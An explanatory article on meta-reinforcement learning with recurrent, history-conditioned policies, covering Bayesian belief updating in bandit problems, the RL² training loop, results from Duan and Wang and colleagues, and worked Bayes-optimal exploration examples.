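# Meta-reinforcement learning with history-conditioned policies, and how agents represent uncertainty about their task

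## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its task?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Usually the agent practises a single problem for a long time. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it on many related problems instead, so that it learns new ones from the same family quickly. One way to do this is to train a neural network with memory, without a label for the problem it faces. The network's choices come to depend on everything that has happened since the problem began. This rule for choosing actions is called a history-conditioned policy.

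An agent that is uncertain about its task starts each problem without some of the facts it needs and learns them as it acts. Probability theory determines how uncertain it should be at each moment. It is harder to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to that uncertainty, which requires empirical evidence.

### The decision problem

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Each arm has its own fixed probability of giving a *reward* of 1 rather than 0 when pulled. The *action* is the choice of arm, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action. The *return* is the total reward over the whole run of pulls, often discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

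The *state* is the current condition of the environment. In a maze, it is the agent's position. A bandit has only one state, because pulling an arm doesn't change the machine.

These parts together make a Markov decision process, or MDP. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) defines it by seven items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the number of steps. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything in the past that makes a difference to the future.

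If the agent knows the bandit's payout rates, it can pull the better arm every time and doesn't need memory.

### Hiding the task

Now suppose the agent doesn't know the rates. Each arm pays with probability 0.25 or 0.75, and a separate coin toss sets each arm's rate before the agent arrives. There are four possible machines, which are equally likely and look identical. Each is a *task*, a decision problem with its details fixed. The *task distribution* gives the probability of each task. A *trial* is all the interaction an agent has with one task, and it can contain several episodes, such as repeated runs through the same maze. Duan and colleagues use "trial" this way, but some other papers call the whole interaction an episode.

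In a trial of two pulls, an agent without memory can only fix a probability of pulling left, and whatever that probability is, it wins half its pulls on average, for an expected return of 1. An agent with memory can do better by using the result of its first pull. If it pulls left and wins, the left arm's expected payout rises to 0.625 (calculated below), so it should pull left again. If it loses, the left arm's expected payout falls to 0.375, so it should switch to the untried right arm, whose expected payout is still 0.5. The second pull is therefore worth 0.5625 on average, which raises the expected return to 1.0625. An agent that knew both arms' payout rates from the start would have an expected return of 1.25.

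The gain is small because, with two pulls, the agent has only one left to use what it learned from the first. But the agent faced the same machine in both cases and the right action differed, so a policy that depends only on the current observation can't reliably choose correctly in both.

This argument depends on the task distribution. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) points out that no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, so there is no best way to learn until somebody specifies which problems are likely. In Bayesian terms, the task distribution is the agent's *prior*, the probability of each task before any evidence comes in.

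### Belief and Bayes' rule

The bandit with hidden rates is an example of *partial observability*, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the environment's state. Such a problem is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, put meta-reinforcement learning in this form by making the task part of the state. The full state is a pair (x, w), where x is what the agent can see and w is the task, which is drawn from the task distribution at the start of the trial and stays fixed throughout. Given x, w and the action, what happens next does not depend on the past, so the Markov property holds for the pair. But the agent sees only x, so the best policy generally depends on the full history of observations, actions and rewards.

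The history gives the agent evidence about w. The agent's *belief*, also called the *posterior*, is the probability distribution over tasks given everything seen so far. It is computed with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the prior probability of each task by the probability that the task would have produced the observed results, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

Take a single arm that pays with probability 0.25 or 0.75, equally likely beforehand. The agent pulls it and wins. A good arm would have done this with probability 0.75 and a bad one with probability 0.25, so the posterior probability that the arm is good is

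(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

After a second win, the 0.75 takes the place of the prior:

(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9.

The chance of winning on the next pull is the average of the two possible win rates, weighted by the agent's belief in each. After one win, it is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, the figure used above.

| Results so far | Probability that the arm is good | Chance that the next pull pays |
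|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| one win | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| two wins | 0.90 | 0.700 |
| one loss | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| one win, one loss, in either order | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| two wins, one loss, in any order | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Humplik and colleagues give the general formula. For a history of observations x, actions a and rewards r,

p(w | history) ∝ p(w) · p(x₀ | w) · ∏ₜ P(rₜ, xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, w),

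where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". In the bandit this comes down to the prior times one factor for each pull. The agent's policy does not appear anywhere in the formula. The agent chooses without access to w, so the probabilities of its own choices are the same under every task and cancel out. Two agents that have made the same pulls and had the same results should therefore hold the same belief, even if one chose by careful planning and the other at random. An experimenter who has the task distribution and the record of a trial can compute that belief without opening up the agent at all.

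The same history can lead to different beliefs under different task distributions. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained some of their agents on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always summed to one. If one arm has a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.75, and either arm is equally likely to be the better one, a loss on the left arm raises the expected payout of the right arm from 0.5 to 0.625. If the arms were independent, the right arm's expected payout would stay at 0.5.

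Uncertainty about the task is also different from randomness in the rewards. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward with probability 0.5, and another is equally likely to have a reward probability of 0.25 or 0.75. The next pull has the same chance of a reward on either arm. But a win on the second arm raises its expected chance of reward to 0.625, while a win on the first leaves it at 0.5. Since the agent can learn only from the second arm, an agent with many pulls left has a reason to try it apart from the next reward. This creates the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which a policy that tracked only the chance of an immediate reward would miss.

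### How much of the history does the agent need?

A history grows with every pull, but the agent doesn't need most of it to compute its belief. For the single arm, each win multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 3 and each loss divides them by 3, so after m wins and n losses the odds are 3^(m − n), whatever the order. The agent can therefore discard the sequence and keep only the two counts without changing its belief. A summary that keeps everything needed for the best prediction or action is a *sufficient statistic*, and it is *minimal* if it keeps nothing else. Here the difference m − n is enough to compute the belief, so the two counts are sufficient but not minimal. With two independent arms, the agent can keep a pair of counts for each.

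Humplik and colleagues show that, when the tasks are MDPs, the belief is a sufficient statistic, so an optimal agent can choose its actions from the current observation and the belief alone and ignore the rest of the history. This result applies to trials without a fixed end. When the number of pulls is limited, the agent must also track how many remain, because exploration is less useful when little time is left to use what it learns.

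Bandits are an easy case because the counts are simple. In complex settings, maintaining the exact posterior is generally intractable, according to *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), which studies controllers that must adapt to an unknown task without breaking safety limits. Exact updating also requires the probability that each task assigns to each outcome, and a designer who can simulate tasks may have no formula for these probabilities. Researchers are therefore interested in networks that might learn a usable summary through training.

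### Memory in a recurrent network

A feedforward network computes its output from the current input only. A *recurrent* network also uses its own activations from the previous step. It carries these forward as a vector h, called the *hidden state*, and updates it by hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ; θ), where xₜ is the current input and θ is the weights. The function f and the weights are the same at every step. If the input includes the last action and reward, hₜ can depend on the whole history of the trial, even though its size is fixed.

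For the single-arm bandit, the network's hidden state needs only one number, h. It starts at zero, increases by log 3 (about 1.10) after each win, and decreases by the same amount after each loss. The network outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is the exact posterior (0.75 after one win and 0.9 after two). It learns about the arm without any change to its weights.

That network is hand-made, though. Wang and colleagues trained bandit agents with 48 hidden units to get more reward, without specifying what the units should store. A network trained this way might store win and loss counts, the belief, just the last few results, or some mixture that has no simple name. Fixed-size memory usually loses some information, and training on reward penalises lost information only when it leads to worse actions.

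### Where the idea came from

The Bayesian side is older. In 1956 Richard Bellman showed how dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision, could find the best balance of exploration and exploitation in a bandit with a prior over its rates. *Optimal learning*, Duff's doctoral dissertation (2002), extended this kind of analysis to MDPs with unknown parameters. Duff defined optimal learning as the behaviour that maximises expected total reward over the agent's entire interaction with its environment, given a distribution of environments it is likely to meet. The problem becomes what Duff called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose "hyperstates" combine the ordinary state with the current information about the unknown parameters. The number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so Duff used simulation and function approximation to find good policies.

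Work on learning inside a network's activations began separately, with supervised problems, in which the network receives correct answers. Cotter and Conwell argued in 1990 that a recurrent network can learn while its weights stay fixed. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained networks to do this. They presented sequences of examples, each from a different function, and at every step gave the network a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one. The network's error was large whenever the function changed, then fell within a few examples. On simple Boolean functions, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded. Its structure helps it preserve information over many steps. The trained LSTM could approximate quadratic functions of two variables after about 35 examples. They also interpreted the result in Bayesian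 terms, saying that training on the family of functions shifts the prior of the learned procedure.

A reinforcement learning agent is not told the correct action. It sees the reward only for the action it took, so it has to choose what evidence to gather as well as interpret it. In 2016 Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, applied the recurrent approach to this setting with deep networks. Both groups fed past actions and rewards into the network. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed the network's weights slowly across many tasks (the *outer loop*), while its activations adapted quickly within each task (the *inner loop*). Duan and colleagues named their method RL². *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) contrasts this memory-based approach with gradient-based methods, which adapt the weights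 to each new task with further gradient steps.

### Three separate questions

Duan and colleagues reasoned that if different tasks call for different strategies, the agent "must act differently according to its belief" about which task it is in. This is reasonable as a claim about behaviour, but as a claim about what the network contains, it conflates three questions that can have different answers.

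An agent can be uncertain in the sense that it behaves as if it held a belief about its task. An observer can judge this from the agent's choices alone, but choices can mislead. For example, a rule that stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss matches the best policy exactly in the two-pull trials above, even though it stores only the last result. The rule can fail in a longer trial. Suppose the left arm has given two wins and then a loss, the right arm is untried, and one pull remains. The rule switches to the right arm, although the left arm has a 0.625 chance of winning and the right arm only 0.5.

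To test whether an agent's belief about its task can be read from its activations, an experimenter can compute the correct posterior at each step and fit a small model, called a *probe*, to predict it from the hidden state. Good choices do not guarantee that the activations represent the belief in a convenient form. De Vries (2026), in *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, concluded that uncertainty in recurrent meta-reinforcement learning agents is obscured in their activations.

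A probe may recover a belief from the agent's activations even if that belief plays no part in the agent's choice of arm. The direct test of whether the belief drives the agent's actions is to alter the activations that seem to carry it, leave the real history unchanged, and see whether the agent now pulls the arm that the altered belief would favour.

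## How is an RL² agent trained, and what did the first ones learn?

The outer loop of RL² adjusts the network's weights only to increase reward, and no step computes a belief about the task. If the network learns to track uncertainty, it does so because tracking it increased reward during training. The details of the training procedure determine which facts about the past are useful to store.

### The training loop

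Duan and colleagues describe the procedure in words and a diagram, and Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it out as pseudocode. With the termination flag that Duan and colleagues include, it runs like this:

```
choose starting weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    for each trial in a batch:
        draw a task from the task distribution
        reset the hidden state h
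        set previous action, reward and flag to placeholder values
        for each episode of the trial:
            put the agent in a starting state of the same task
            for each step of the episode:
                h ← f(h, observation, previous action,
                      previous reward, termination flag; θ)
                draw an action from π(· | h; θ)
                take the action; record the reward and the flag
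    change θ to increase the expected return over a whole trial
```

Only the last line changes the weights θ, so within a trial the agent can adapt only through h. After training, the experimenter drops that line and runs the rest on new tasks. In one bandit experiment by Wang and colleagues, training took 20,000 trials of 100 pulls each, or two million pulls. The trained agent then had 100 pulls in each new bandit to find the better arm.

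The pseudocode uses "trial" and "episode" as Duan and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues use "episode" for all the interaction with one task and "trial" for a single choice within it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, also puts several trials inside an episode, but each trial is a full run from a starting state to an end state.

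### Why each step is there

Training draws a new task for every trial so that the network can't store a single task's solution in its weights. If the left arm were better in every trial, the network could learn a fixed preference for it and would need no memory. The designer only needs to be able to sample tasks, as Duan and colleagues point out, and doesn't need to know the outcome probabilities that exact updating requires. The task distribution acts as a prior because the network gets more practice on common tasks than on rare ones.

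The hidden state h is reset between trials because each task is drawn independently, so results from the last bandit are no evidence about the next one. The reset also puts the network in the same state at the start of every trial. Without it, the network would have to learn to detect that the task had changed and to discard what it had stored.

The agent receives the previous reward as an input because it needs evidence about facts it lacks, such as the payout rates or the position of a goal. Beck and colleagues note that this sets meta-reinforcement learning apart from other partially observable problems, where the observation does not normally include the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed only this input, the agents performed at chance on all the bandit tasks, even though the outer loop still used the rewards to adjust the weights. Chance performance is expected when each arm is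 equally likely to be the better one, because a history without rewards contains no evidence about which arm to prefer.

The network also needs its previous action as an input. It outputs only probabilities, and a random draw selects the action, so without this input the network could not identify which arm produced the reward. The termination flag marks the end of an episode, so an agent that reaches the goal of a maze and reappears at the start can distinguish the reset from a corridor that leads back there.

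The hidden state h carries over between episodes of the same trial. The maze's walls and goal stay in place, so an agent that has found the goal in one episode can go straight to it in the next if it keeps its memory. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at each new episode, but found no improvement.

Finally, the outer loop maximises return over the whole trial. Suppose a detour lowers reward by 0.2 in the first episode but reveals a shortcut that raises it by 0.5 in the second. The detour increases the trial's return by 0.3, so the outer loop reinforces it, whereas an algorithm that counted only the first episode's reward would train the agent to avoid it. Beck and colleagues describe a variant in which the first few episodes don't count towards the objective. This encourages riskier exploration and suits applications where early failures are harmless.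 In RL², every reward counts from the first step, so the agent has to weigh what it might learn by exploring against the reward it might lose.

### How training on reward shapes the memory

Beck and colleagues write the objective as

J(θ) = E_w [ E [ ∑ₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ].

The outer expectation is over tasks w drawn from the task distribution, and the inner one is over everything random within a trial, including the agent's own choices. The sum runs over every step of the trial, across episode boundaries.

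Both founding groups maximised this with *policy-gradient* methods. In their simplest form, these compute an *advantage* Aₜ for each action: the discounted reward that followed it, minus a prediction of that reward known as the baseline. The algorithm then moves the weights in the direction

∑ₜ Aₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ),

averaged over the batch. Actions that led to more reward than predicted become more likely, and actions that led to less become less likely. Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic (A2C), and added a bonus for random choices that they reduced to zero over the course of training in the bandit experiments.

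The baseline also needs a memory, because an agent that has already found a good arm can expect more reward from the rest of the trial than one that hasn't, even though the bandit looks the same to both. Duan and colleagues therefore made the baseline a recurrent network too.

The network has to learn what to remember. Because hₜ depends on all the earlier inputs through the same weights θ, the derivative of log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) includes terms from the earlier steps. If a loss on the third pull is relevant to the right choice on the ninth, the gradient favours weights that preserve some information about it until then. Wang and colleagues computed gradients over 100 steps for their 100-pull bandits, enough to link the last pull to the first. The learning signal is indirect, though, because storing a fact is reinforced only when a later action uses it and happens to turn out well.

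### Bandits with up to 50 arms

Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payout rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and trained a network with 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM units but simpler. They compared it with established strategies, giving the true task distribution to those that could use it. The greedy strategy pulls the arm with the highest estimated payout. Thompson sampling draws one set of payout rates from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest sampled rate. The Gittins strategy computes an index for each arm from that arm's results alone and pulls the arm with the highest index. This is optimal when the arms are independent, the pulls never end, and future payouts are discounted. The researchers had to approximate the Gittins indices.

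The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits for some of their settings.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
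| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls and 5 arms, RL² scored 6.7 and Gittins scored 6.6. This is weak evidence of skilful exploration, since the greedy strategy also scored 6.6. The results for 100 pulls are more informative because the greedy strategy scored much lower there, while RL² stayed within half a point of Gittins in both settings shown. RL² could score slightly higher because most of the published strategies are designed for good long-run performance, whereas RL² was trained on the exact number of pulls it would get.

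With 500 pulls and 50 arms, RL² scored 438.9 and Gittins scored 463.7. RL²'s improvement over random play was 88% of Gittins's. RL² also scored below UCB1, which adds a bonus to the estimated payout of arms it has tried less often and scored 457.6. The best of 50 such arms pays out about 98% of the time on average, so an agent that knew the rates would collect about 490.

Either the network could not carry out a strategy this good, or the outer loop had failed to find the right weights. To find out which explained the gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning on records of the Gittins strategy playing bandits. This gave the network an action to copy at every step, so it did not have to discover a strategy from rewards. The trained network matched the Gittins strategy on new bandits, which showed that the architecture was good enough and the shortfall came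 from the outer-loop optimisation.

For 50 independent arms, the win and loss counts for each arm are a sufficient statistic, 100 numbers in total. The network had 256 units, so a shortfall in reward is poor evidence that an agent lacked the capacity to represent the belief.

The imitation test does not show which part of the outer loop was at fault. The discount factor may have contributed. Duan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which weights a reward 100 steps away at about 37% of an immediate one and a reward 500 steps away at less than 1%, but their scores weight every reward equally. An agent trained this way has too little incentive to explore early for the sake of the last few hundred pulls. Duan and colleagues called for better reinforcement learning algorithms and thought that very long trials might also need better architectures.

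### Random MDPs and mazes

An action in a bandit problem gives the agent information but doesn't change its state. Duan and colleagues next used random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, drawing new transition probabilities and average rewards for each trial. Every episode lasted 10 steps and began in the same state.

With 10 episodes per trial, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best rival, a method that adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and actions. At 50 episodes, RL² was slightly ahead of the best rival, with 936.1 against 930.7. At 100 episodes it was behind, with 1913.7 against 1973.9 for an optimistic form of posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to MDPs.

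Duan and colleagues attribute RL²'s early lead to stopping exploration sooner. Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps to learn about 50 state-action pairs, an average of two visits to each. That is too few to learn the whole MDP, so exploiting what it has already found works better than continuing to explore. RL² can learn to do this because the trial length is part of the problem it trains on. They attribute its later deficit to the outer loop, whose optimisation problem is harder when trials are long. The bandit results follow the same pattern.

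The next experiments used mazes that the agent saw only as images. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at each step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Each trial had two episodes of up to 250 steps in the same maze. Training used 1,000 combinations of layout and target, and testing used 1,000 others. In small mazes, the size used in training, successful episodes took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. In 91.7% of these mazes, the second episode was no longer than the first.

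The agent evidently used what it had found in the first episode, but not reliably. In some mazes it reached the target in the first episode, then searched for it again in the second as if it had never found it. When the researchers let it continue to a fifth episode, the average episode length rose slightly, to 43.9 steps. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

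Wang and colleagues discuss a navigation experiment by Mirowski and colleagues. In a maze with a fixed layout, a recurrent agent took about 100 steps to reach a hidden goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. The control, a feedforward network that saw only the current image, showed no such improvement.

### Learned strategies that fit the tasks

Duan and colleagues mostly used task distributions with little structure, such as bandits whose arms have unrelated payout rates. Wang and colleagues were more interested in structured distributions, where a learned strategy can take shortcuts that a general-purpose method would miss. They began with a simple case for comparison, a two-armed bandit in which each arm's payout rate was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Their network received the last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull.

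They measured *regret*, the expected reward lost by not pulling the better arm:

R_T = ∑ₜ (μ* − μ_{aₜ}),

where μ* is the payout rate of the better arm and μ_{aₜ} that of the arm chosen at step t. Over 100 pulls, the trained agents had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins strategy. These results are averages for the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings. Wang and colleagues selected the five on one set of test trials and measured them on another, so the comparison is fair to the chosen agents. But it shows what the method can reach with tuning, and a typical run may do worse.

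Wang and colleagues also trained agents on bandits whose payout rates could change during a trial. The two rates always summed to one, so when one arm got worse the other got better. The rates changed often in some trials and rarely in others, and the agent was not told which kind of trial it was in. It therefore faced uncertainty about both the current rates and how quickly old results would go out of date.

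A standard model for such problems is the Rescorla-Wagner rule from the study of animal learning. It keeps an estimated value V for an arm and updates it after each reward r by

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. If V is 0.8 and the arm fails to pay, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.72, while a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. High rates suit a bandit that changes often, because they discard old results quickly.

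The trained network had lower regret than the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the best fixed learning rate α, UCB, and a version of Thompson sampling that assumed a single rate of change. Wang and colleagues then fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to the network's choices. Models with a separate α for each block of trials fitted better than models with a fixed one, and the fitted α was higher where the payout rates changed more often. As a check, they applied the same analysis to the choices of a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a fixed α, and found that using a separate α for each block did not improve the fit.

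So the network's behaviour adapted to the volatility of the trial, even though its weights were frozen. The fitted α describes the network's choices and need not correspond to any quantity inside it. Adding a parameter for unexplained choices improved the fit further, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that the network was not following the Rescorla-Wagner rule exactly. A learner that always assumed the same volatility could also show some of this adaptation. Volatile trials contain more surprising results, which would make such a learner less certain of the current rates and more responsive to the next result.

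### The two-step task

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two ways of choosing actions. A *model-free* learner stores how much reward each action has brought in the past, while a *model-based* learner uses knowledge of where each action leads to work out which is best. Researchers often use the two-step task to tell these apart, and Wang and colleagues gave a version of it to their network.

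The agent starts in state S1 and has two actions. The first leads to state S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25. For the second action, these probabilities are reversed. One of these states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Which state is better changes at random from trial to trial, but the transition probabilities are always the same.

Suppose the agent takes the second action, ends up in S2 against the odds, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner repeats the action that paid. But the reward is evidence about S2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that S2 is the better destination rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so its expected payout is

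0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

while that of S3 is 0.18. The first action is now worth 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66, and the second only 0.34. The agent should switch, even though its last choice succeeded.

The trained network's tendency to repeat an action depended on the combination of reward and transition, a pattern that researchers usually interpret as model-based. A2C, which trained the network, is a model-free algorithm, so the strategy a network runs in its activations can look quite different from the algorithm that produced it.

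Akam and colleagues had already shown that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their network did this. The transition probabilities never changed, so training could build a fixed rule into the weights: after a reward in S2, take the first action; after a reward in S3, take the second. A network that follows this rule never has to look ahead. It is impossible to tell from the network's choices alone whether it follows such a rule or computes expected payouts from a belief about S2 and S3.

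In the last of their own experiments, Wang and colleagues used a task that Harlow had given to monkeys in 1949. The agent repeatedly sees the same two images, in random left-right positions. One image always gives a reward of 1, and the other a reward of −1. The first choice has to be a guess, but its outcome removes all uncertainty. After training, successful agents chose correctly from the second choice onwards, even with images they had never seen before. Whether training succeeded depended heavily on the network and on chance. With the best settings, 43% of the runs with a two-layer LSTM reached the maximum score, compared with 26% of the runs with a single layer.

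### How researchers train recurrent agents now

Researchers still use the 2016 training loop, with newer components. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, keep memory across the episodes of a task and maximise return over the full trial. They train with either proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common successor to TRPO, or evolution strategies, which need no gradients. Their networks range from simple recurrent ones and GRUs to Mamba, a recent design for long sequences. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, use the same four inputs as Duan and colleagues and train with PPO over whole trials, but replace the hidden vector with a small model that keeps learning during the trial. Their baselines include the original RL². RL² remains limited on harder problems. On *Meta-World+* (2025), a benchmark of simulated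 robot manipulation, RL² trained with PPO achieves only modest overall performance.

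## What would a Bayes-optimal agent do?

The last section compared RL²'s scores with those of strategies that people designed. A stricter comparison is with the *Bayes-optimal policy*, the policy with the highest expected return when tasks come from the task distribution and the agent has to infer which one it faces.

A Bayes-optimal agent earns the highest average return over the task distribution, but another policy may do better on a single task. For example, on a bandit whose left arm is better, no policy does better on average than always pulling the left arm. Jacko (2019) calculated a less trivial case exactly in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*. When the arms paid out at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior lost more reward than a simpler rule that chooses each pull as if it were the last chance to learn.

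### Making the belief part of the state

In Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state is a pair (x, b), where x is the visible state of the environment and b is the belief, which gives each task w a probability b(w). As *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains, this turns the learning problem into a planning problem. The agent can't observe its task, but it can always compute its belief, so nothing in the new state is hidden.

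To plan, the agent needs the probability of each outcome of an action a. It doesn't know the task, so it averages over tasks:

P(r, x′ | x, b, a) = ∑_w b(w) · P(r, x′ | x, a, w).

Once the agent has seen the reward r and the next state x′, Bayes' rule determines the new belief:

b′(w) = b(w) · P(r, x′ | x, a, w) / P(r, x′ | x, b, a).

After one win on the single arm from the first section, the agent believes the arm is good with probability 0.75. The next pull has a 0.625 chance of raising that belief to 0.9 and a 0.375 chance of lowering it to 0.5. The agent can therefore work out in advance what it might come to believe and how likely each change is.

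The value of a state and belief follows from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can come next:

V_k(x, b) = max_a ∑_{r, x′} P(r, x′ | x, b, a) · [ r + V_{k−1}(x′, b′) ].

Here V_k(x, b) is the highest expected total reward from the next k steps, and V₀ = 0. For an endless trial with discounting, the same equation holds without the k and with the second term multiplied by γ. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) describes how backward induction solves the equation when the number of steps is limited. A program computes V₁ for every state and belief the agent could have at the last step, uses those values to compute V₂, and continues back to the start of the trial. The action that attains the maximum at each point is the Bayes-optimal one.

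Quantities other than the belief can serve as b. *ContraBAR* (Choshen and Tamar, 2023) uses the term Bayes-adaptive MDP for any summary of the history that predicts both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. Win and loss counts are one such summary. A network could therefore act Bayes-optimally without holding a list of task probabilities.

### An unknown arm against a known one

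In the Bellman equation, what the agent learns from an action has an effect only through the new belief b′, which matters only if it leads to a better action later. The equation has no separate bonus for unfamiliar actions, whereas many exploration methods add one and the designer has to choose its size. At the last step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward because there are no later actions to improve.

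A two-armed bandit shows how this sets the amount of exploration. One arm gives a reward with known probability L. The other arm's reward probability is unknown, and at first every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After w wins and l losses on the unknown arm, the chance that it gives a reward next time is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss.

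With one pull left, the agent should try the unknown arm if L is below 1/2.

With two pulls left, suppose L lies between 1/2 and 2/3. If the agent tries the unknown arm and wins, it should pull it again, with a 2/3 chance of another win. If it loses, it should switch to the known arm. Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth

1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · L = 5/6 + L/2.

Two pulls of the known arm are worth 2L. This equals the value of trying the unknown arm first when L = 5/9, or about 0.556, so the agent should try the unknown arm first if L is lower.

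With three pulls left and L in the same range, a win on the first pull leaves two more. The agent should pull the unknown arm again, since its chance of paying is now 2/3. A second win raises this chance to 3/4, while a loss lowers it to 1/2, and then the known arm is better. The last two pulls are worth

2/3 + 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · L = 7/6 + L/3.

After a loss on the first pull, the agent should use the known arm for both remaining pulls, which are worth 2L. Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth

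1/2 + 1/2 · (7/6 + L/3) + 1/2 · 2L = 13/12 + 7L/6.

This equals 3L, the value of staying with the known arm, at L = 13/22.

| Pulls left | Try the unknown arm first if L is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |
| 3 | 13/22 ≈ 0.591 |
| 4 | 77/125 = 0.616 |

At the threshold, the agent only needs to compare trying the unknown arm with staying on the known arm for all remaining pulls. The agent learns nothing from pulling the known arm and has one fewer pull left afterwards, so if that arm was the right choice once, it remains the right choice. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits this result to Bradt, Johnson and Karlin (1956).

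When L is 0.55 and three pulls are left, trying the unknown arm first gives an expected total reward of 1.725, compared with 1.65 for staying with the known arm. Trying the unknown arm lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.05, because that arm yields a reward only half the time, but it raises the expected total reward of the last two pulls from 1.10 to 1.225. Waiting one pull before trying the unknown arm would give only about 1.658, because fewer pulls would remain to use the result.

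Thompson sampling instead draws a rate for the unknown arm from the agent's belief and pulls that arm if the rate exceeds 0.55. For an untried arm, this happens 45% of the time, however many pulls are left, so the agent can try the unknown arm on the last pull, when the information is no longer useful. Over three pulls it earns about 1.634 on average, slightly less than an agent that never tries the unknown arm.

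### Paying for information

In some bandits, the agent doesn't have to give up any reward to learn. When the two payout rates always sum to one, as in some of the bandits that Wang and colleagues used, the agent learns the same amount from either arm, so it should always pull the one with the higher expected payout. Jacko also credits Bradt, Johnson and Karlin with proving this.

Wang and colleagues therefore built a problem in which learning means giving up some immediate reward. It has eleven arms, and each trial lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms is the target and always gives a reward of 5, while the other nine always give 1. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals the target, so a reward of 0.2 means that the second arm is the target. The target changes at random between trials, but the eleventh arm always reveals it.

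On the first pull, any of the ten ordinary arms has an expected reward of (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4. The informative arm's is only 0.55. The totals over five pulls put them in a different order:

| Strategy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Ask first, then pull the target four times | 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 |
| Guess once at random, then ask if wrong | 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.55 + 3 × 5) = 17.395 |
| Guess a new arm each time until the target turns up | 11.0 |

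In the last row, the agent has a one in ten chance of finding the target on each of its five pulls, which would give it totals of 25, 21, 17, 13 and 9 respectively. Half the time it never finds the target and collects 5.

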